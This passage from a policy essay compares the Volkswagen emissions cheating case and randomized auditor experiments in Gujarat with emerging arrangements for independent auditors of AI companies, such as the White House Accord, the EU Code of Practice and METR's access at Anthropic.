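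Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi had made a different, 3-litre engine that also had a defeat device. When CARB asked about this engine in March 2015, Audi employees falsely said it did not have the same problem, and CARB approved the cars the next day. Later that year, CARB ran two models with the engine through test patterns the company had not expected and found the same kind of behaviour, as CARB (2015) told Volkswagen in a letter. Volkswagen publicly denied the accusation on 2 November, but Audi conceded the point on 19 November.

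### What Volkswagen paid

The main costs in the United States come from the plea agreement and from the EPA's *Volkswagen Clean Air Act Civil Settlement* (2017).

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Buying back or repairing cars with the 2-litre engine and compensating their owners | Up to $10.0 billion |
| Projects to reduce NOx from other sources | $2.9 billion |
| Investment in electric vehicles and charging | $2.0 billion |
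| Criminal fine | $2.8 billion |
| Civil penalties | $1.5 billion |
| Total | Up to $19.3 billion |

The total is about $33,000 per car, and it leaves out compensation for owners of cars with the larger engine. Fines and civil penalties make up only 22% of it. More than half was for customers, who had paid for what Volkswagen advertised as "clean diesel". Karpoff and colleagues found that a company can lose far more than the fine when it deceives people it does business with. Volkswagen's case fits that finding, although much of its loss came through legal settlements rather than lost sales.

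The criminal fine could have been much larger. Prosecutors calculated a minimum of $17.1 billion under federal sentencing guidelines. They reduced that by about 20% because Volkswagen cooperated with the investigation, then credited the company with $11 billion for its settlements with owners and its payments to reduce pollution.

### Why the threat of penalties failed

Becker's condition suggests that Volkswagen's managers either expected an enormous gain or thought they were unlikely to be caught. The law allowed civil penalties of up to $37,500 per car, or about $22 billion for all 585,000 cars. A hypothetical gain of $5,000 per car would have totaled $2.9 billion. If the managers had expected that gain and foreseen the eventual cost of $19.3 billion, cheating would have paid only if they put the chance of discovery below about 15%.

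Volkswagen employees had some reason to think they could avoid detection, since they knew exactly how regulators would measure the cars. In November 2006, employees explained the software to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. He told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. He evidently knew the software might be discovered but thought the company could prevent it. The plea agreement does not indicate that anyone weighed the fines against the profits at that stage.

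Managers might also have expected a much smaller penalty. In 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, settled similar allegations involving 1.3 million engines. They agreed to pay an $83.4 million penalty and spend more than $1 billion overall, according to the EPA. The penalty was a record for an environmental case but came to only $64 per engine, and the total cost to around $800. If cheating gained $5,000 per vehicle, it would have been worth $800 even if discovery was certain. The manufacturers denied breaking the law, and part of their defence was that the EPA knew about the designs and the test (Transport Topics, *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test*).

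Volkswagen wanted to take the risk because of commercial pressure. Selling diesels in the United States was an important strategic goal, but managers realized they could not design an engine that met the new NOx limit and also attracted enough buyers. In cars with the larger engine, the cheating reduced the use of a fluid that removes NOx from the exhaust, which allowed a smaller fluid tank, a bigger boot and longer intervals between services. Michael Horn, the head of Volkswagen's American company, told Congress that he personally attributed the cheating to "pressure in the system" to find solutions, combined with pressure on costs.

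Horn also blamed lower-level engineers, who he said had acted without the knowledge of top company officials (The Washington Times, 2015). The plea agreement contradicts his account of who was responsible. Engineers objected to the software in 2006, and some employees raised concerns again in 2013, but managers overruled them each time. One of those managers later supervised about 10,000 people. However, the managers described in the agreement ranked below Volkswagen's management board, so the agreement does not establish what the board knew.

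Volkswagen engineers in Germany developed the engines and software, an office in Michigan applied for the certificates, and a centre in California ran tests. Horn (2015), the head of the American business, said in written testimony that he had heard in 2014 that the technical teams had a specific plan to make the cars comply. If he was telling the truth, he was relying on assurances from the department that had created the problem.

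Responsibility also passed from one manager to the next. The manager who approved the software in 2006 left his post in April 2007, before the cars went on sale, and at least three others ran the department between then and 2015. Each new manager had less to gain from confessing, because Volkswagen could be fined for each illegal car and had sold more of them. Such a fine can therefore discourage a company from stopping a fraud as well as from starting one. If Volkswagen had sold 200,000 of the cars by 2012, for example, a manager who confessed then would have exposed it to penalties of up to $7.5 billion.

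The predictable test made cheating look safe, commercial pressure made it attractive, and the increasingly serious consequences of confessing help explain why it lasted so long. The evidence for the first two explanations is stronger because the plea agreement describes both directly.

It is more surprising that no employee told the authorities. If 40 people had known throughout the nine years from design to exposure, and each had even a 2% chance per year of revealing it, the formula for exposure by insiders would make discovery almost certain. In 2015, about 40 employees deleted thousands of files to protect Volkswagen and themselves, after a company lawyer made remarks that several of them took as advice to destroy evidence. People who helped build an illegal product have much more to lose by reporting it than people who merely notice it, so the formula should probably give them less weight.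 The lawyer's part in the deletions is also a reason not to assume that in-house lawyers will make a company more cautious.

### Tests that are harder to anticipate

Daniel Carder, who helped lead the 2014 study that exposed Volkswagen, had belonged to a West Virginia team that pioneered portable emissions testing as part of the 1998 settlement with truck engine makers, according to Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers’ 1998 Battle With EPA*. Kappanna (2015) notes in *Development of a Reference Dataset to Evaluate PEMS Post-Processing Software* that the settlement also led to emissions standards for engines in actual use. Regulators therefore knew that engines could behave differently on the road, and the technology to check existed, well before anyone caught Volkswagen.

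A week after announcing the violation, the EPA told carmakers that it would add screening for defeat devices to its tests. Grundler said of the new approach, "we are going to be unpredictable." CARB also introduced enhanced testing for diesel cars.

Unpredictable tests are particularly effective against a violation that a company repeats in many products. If each model has a 5% chance of a surprise road test each year, a company that uses the same illegal software in six models for six years has an 84% chance of at least one test. In the earlier example, a 15% chance would have made cheating unprofitable. However, regulators would still have to find out why a car had failed.

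The EU was working on road tests before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, using European data that came mostly from participants in an EU working group preparing to add such tests to the approval of new models. The EU has since introduced them. Carmakers know the general conditions of an official road test too, but traffic, hills and weather make it much harder to recognize than a fixed pattern of speeds.

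Under its American settlements, Volkswagen had to test its cars with portable equipment, separate the people who test cars from those who design them, set up a whistleblower system, and accept an independent auditor. The auditor's usefulness depends partly on the auditor's own incentives. The EPA expected approved repairs to cut NOx from most of the cars with the smaller engine by 80 to 90%. A car that had emitted 20 times the limit would still emit two to four times the limit after such a repair.

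Other manufacturers have since faced similar accusations. Cummins, one of the seven companies in the 1998 settlement, later agreed to pay $1.675 billion over claims that some of its diesel engines contained defeat devices. This was the largest civil penalty ever under the Clean Air Act, according to Local News Matters. Recalls and other measures were expected to cost Cummins another $325 million.

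## Auditors paid by the companies they check

Volkswagen had to accept an independent auditor after its emissions fraud, and in September 2026 six AI companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors. An honest auditor could tell a small regulator what happens inside a company without the regulator sending its own inspectors. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, and it may not rehire one who reports problems. The best evidence on how much this conflict of interest matters comes from factories in western India.

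### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the usual system, each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. They needed technical degrees, had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report.

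Despite these safeguards, regulators, auditors and plants all said the system produced unreliable information, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements and made up the results.

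Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a new system on 473 plants, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned about half the plants to the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A common fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's figures matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the more accurate half earned 52,500.

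With repeat measurements, cheating quickly becomes risky as an auditor invents more results. If an auditor invented the results of ten visits, and each visit had an independent 20% chance of being repeated, the chance of at least one repeat would be 89%.

### What the auditors reported and what was true

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, when 59% actually did. About 73% of the auditors' dust readings were just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with only 19% of the repeat measurements.

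The table covers all the air and water pollutants in the comparison. Its figures follow from the study's estimates and are approximate.

| System | Readings above the limit, according to auditors | Readings above the limit, according to repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 15.5% | 44.3% |
| Random assignment, common fund, repeat measurements | 33.1% | 38.5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported about a third as many violations as there were. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

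In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance when the plant had not chosen it, so the new system did not work by attracting more honest people.

Plants also polluted less once their auditors reported truthfully. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all the improvement was in wastewater, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

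The way the regulator enforced the limit explains this pattern. When it acted against plants polluting at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close them or cut off their electricity in over 70% of cases. When it acted against plants just above the limit, it made those threats in fewer than 10% of cases, so these plants had little to fear from an honest audit. The average effect is somewhat uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

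The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the changes would work alone. For example, a common fund would not stop plants from seeking out a lenient auditor if they could still choose one. The researchers also warn that the benefits might fade after two years if the people who repeat the measurements begin to collude with the auditors.

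### Twice as many inspections, hardly less pollution

If auditors are unreliable, a government could send more of its own inspectors instead. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested this with the same regulator during the same years. The experiment doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random.

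In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that the regulator became more than twice as likely to inspect these plants and to cite them for violations. But the plants complied only slightly more, because the extra visits rarely found extreme polluters, which the regulator punishes most heavily.

The regulator had already concentrated its own inspections on the plants it suspected. It inspected half of all plants less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimated that these targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This supports Harrington's idea that regulators get more from a few inspections by aiming them at likely violators.

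Random selection helped in the first experiment but not in the second because the researchers used it for different purposes. In the first, they assigned auditors at random, so plants could no longer pick a friendly one, and every plant in the scheme was still due an audit. In the second, they chose inspection sites at random, which used up visits on plants with little to hide. An AI regulator might assign auditors at random but let them decide where to look, since reading test records at random would almost certainly have missed Anthropic's break-ins.

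The two experiments also suggest that audits and inspections work best together. The regulator chose its targets well given how little it knew about each plant's pollution, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits could provide the missing information, but the regulator would still have to act on it.

### Who chooses the auditors of AI companies

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have internal safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives everyone's reports. The Accord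 creates no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

The EU's Code of Practice also requires companies that sign its safety chapter to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test any model with systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company searches in good time and finds nobody suitable. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies some reason not to search very hard.

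Anthropic has gone further than the Accord requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six researchers have company laptops, desks and internal tools. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it finds a redaction justified.

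| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor may see | Who reads the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant, on dates agreed in advance | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, by lot | A common fund | The same | The same |
| EU Code of Practice | The company | Normally the company | The model and what is needed to test it | The AI Office; the public gets at most a summary |
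| White House Accord | The company | Presumably the company | No stated minimum | A committee of the company's board |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, which raises its own funds | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | The public, after any redactions |

In all three AI arrangements, the company picks its own auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. The Accord is the weakest of the three because its auditors report only to the company's directors, so even an honest report would reach nobody who could impose a penalty. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator had cut off water or power to about 10% of the plants in the year before the study. New York's hiring law has a related weakness because employers can pay for a bias audit and then withhold a bad result.

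### What an honest report costs the auditor

Becker's condition also applies to auditors. Suppose an audit firm earns $5 million a year in profit from an AI company and hopes to keep it as a client for five more years. If an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, it costs the firm $10 million in profit on average. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of exposure, it is more profitable than the harsh one unless exposure would cost the firm more than $200 million. Repeat checks that raised the chance of exposure to 20% would lower that threshold to $50 million. If someone other than the AI company assigned the auditor, an honest report would cost the firm little or nothing.

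*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's proposal for a state-run fund in California would remove the direct payment. But if each company could still choose its auditor, auditors would still compete to be chosen. Duflo and colleagues expected this problem from a common fund without random assignment.

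In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and practitioners called for evaluators to have full editorial control, do no other significant business with the company, and take no payment that depends on their findings. These conditions would rule out the crudest conflicts of interest, but a company could still quietly replace a strict evaluator when the evaluator's contract ended.

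Some auditors also want stricter rules for their own trade. One argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible audit market would protect careful auditors from careless ones who undercut them. He has a commercial interest in such rules, but the prices in Gujarat suggest that he is right about the danger of undercutting.

METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which makes it less dependent on fees than an ordinary audit firm. Critics still doubt its independence. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR's right to publish partly addresses these doubts,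 because Anthropic could not end the arrangement without attracting attention, but that protection depends on people outside the company caring enough to notice.

### Government evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act, a draft that members of the US Congress were discussing in early December, would remove companies' choice of evaluator. Transformer reported that month that the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The draft has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

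Government evaluators could be modeled on bank supervision, in which regulators station resident examiners in the largest banks. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of these examiners, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Government evaluators would not need the AI company's approval to keep their jobs, and they would report their findings to an authority with power to act. Because they would be at the company every day, they could also learn where problems were likely and look there first, as Gujarat's inspectors did.

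Evaluators who share an office with the people they check may come to adopt their views, especially if they hope to work for the company later. The government could rotate evaluators or have a second team repeat some of their work. Recruiting evaluators is harder, as the EU's AI Office found when it struggled to fill its senior safety posts.

### Secrets, scarce experts and missing standards

AI companies have good reason to worry about letting outsiders see their secrets, because an evaluator with wide access is another target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

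A company can reduce this risk by keeping the work on its own premises and computers, as Anthropic does. Many checks also need no dangerous material. For example, an auditor does not need to copy a model's weights to test whether an unauthorized employee could copy them. Secrecy is one of the best arguments for using auditors, because they can read material withheld from the public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report.

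Few people can do this work well. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Six researchers cannot follow everything at a company the size of Anthropic. But only six companies signed the Accord, compared with 473 plants in Gujarat, and evaluators can specialize. Anthropic, for example, also works with SecureBio. Random assignment would be harder with so few qualified firms, and each would need months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for markets like this, so a regulator might choose an auditor at random every three years.

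The lack of standards is a more serious objection. Gujarat's auditors compared a measurement with a legal limit, and a second team could repeat the measurement days later. AI auditors often have neither a limit nor a repeatable test. The Accord requires companies to hire an auditor by 31 December, but each company writes its own minimum standards for safety controls, which are not due until 31 January. An auditor could confirm that a company meets a weak standard and give the public more confidence than is justified. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that poorly designed assessments could do more to protect AI companies than people.

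In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. On this scale, METR's six days at OpenAI would rank well below a team with permanent access. Readers could use the levels to judge how far to trust an audit, but somebody still has to decide how safe a model must be to pass.

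Auditors can do useful work before anyone settles that question. An auditor with access to a company's records can compare them with its statements to check whether and when it ran the tests it described, and whether it told the regulator about every serious incident. These are matters of fact, and a second auditor can repeat a sample of the checks.
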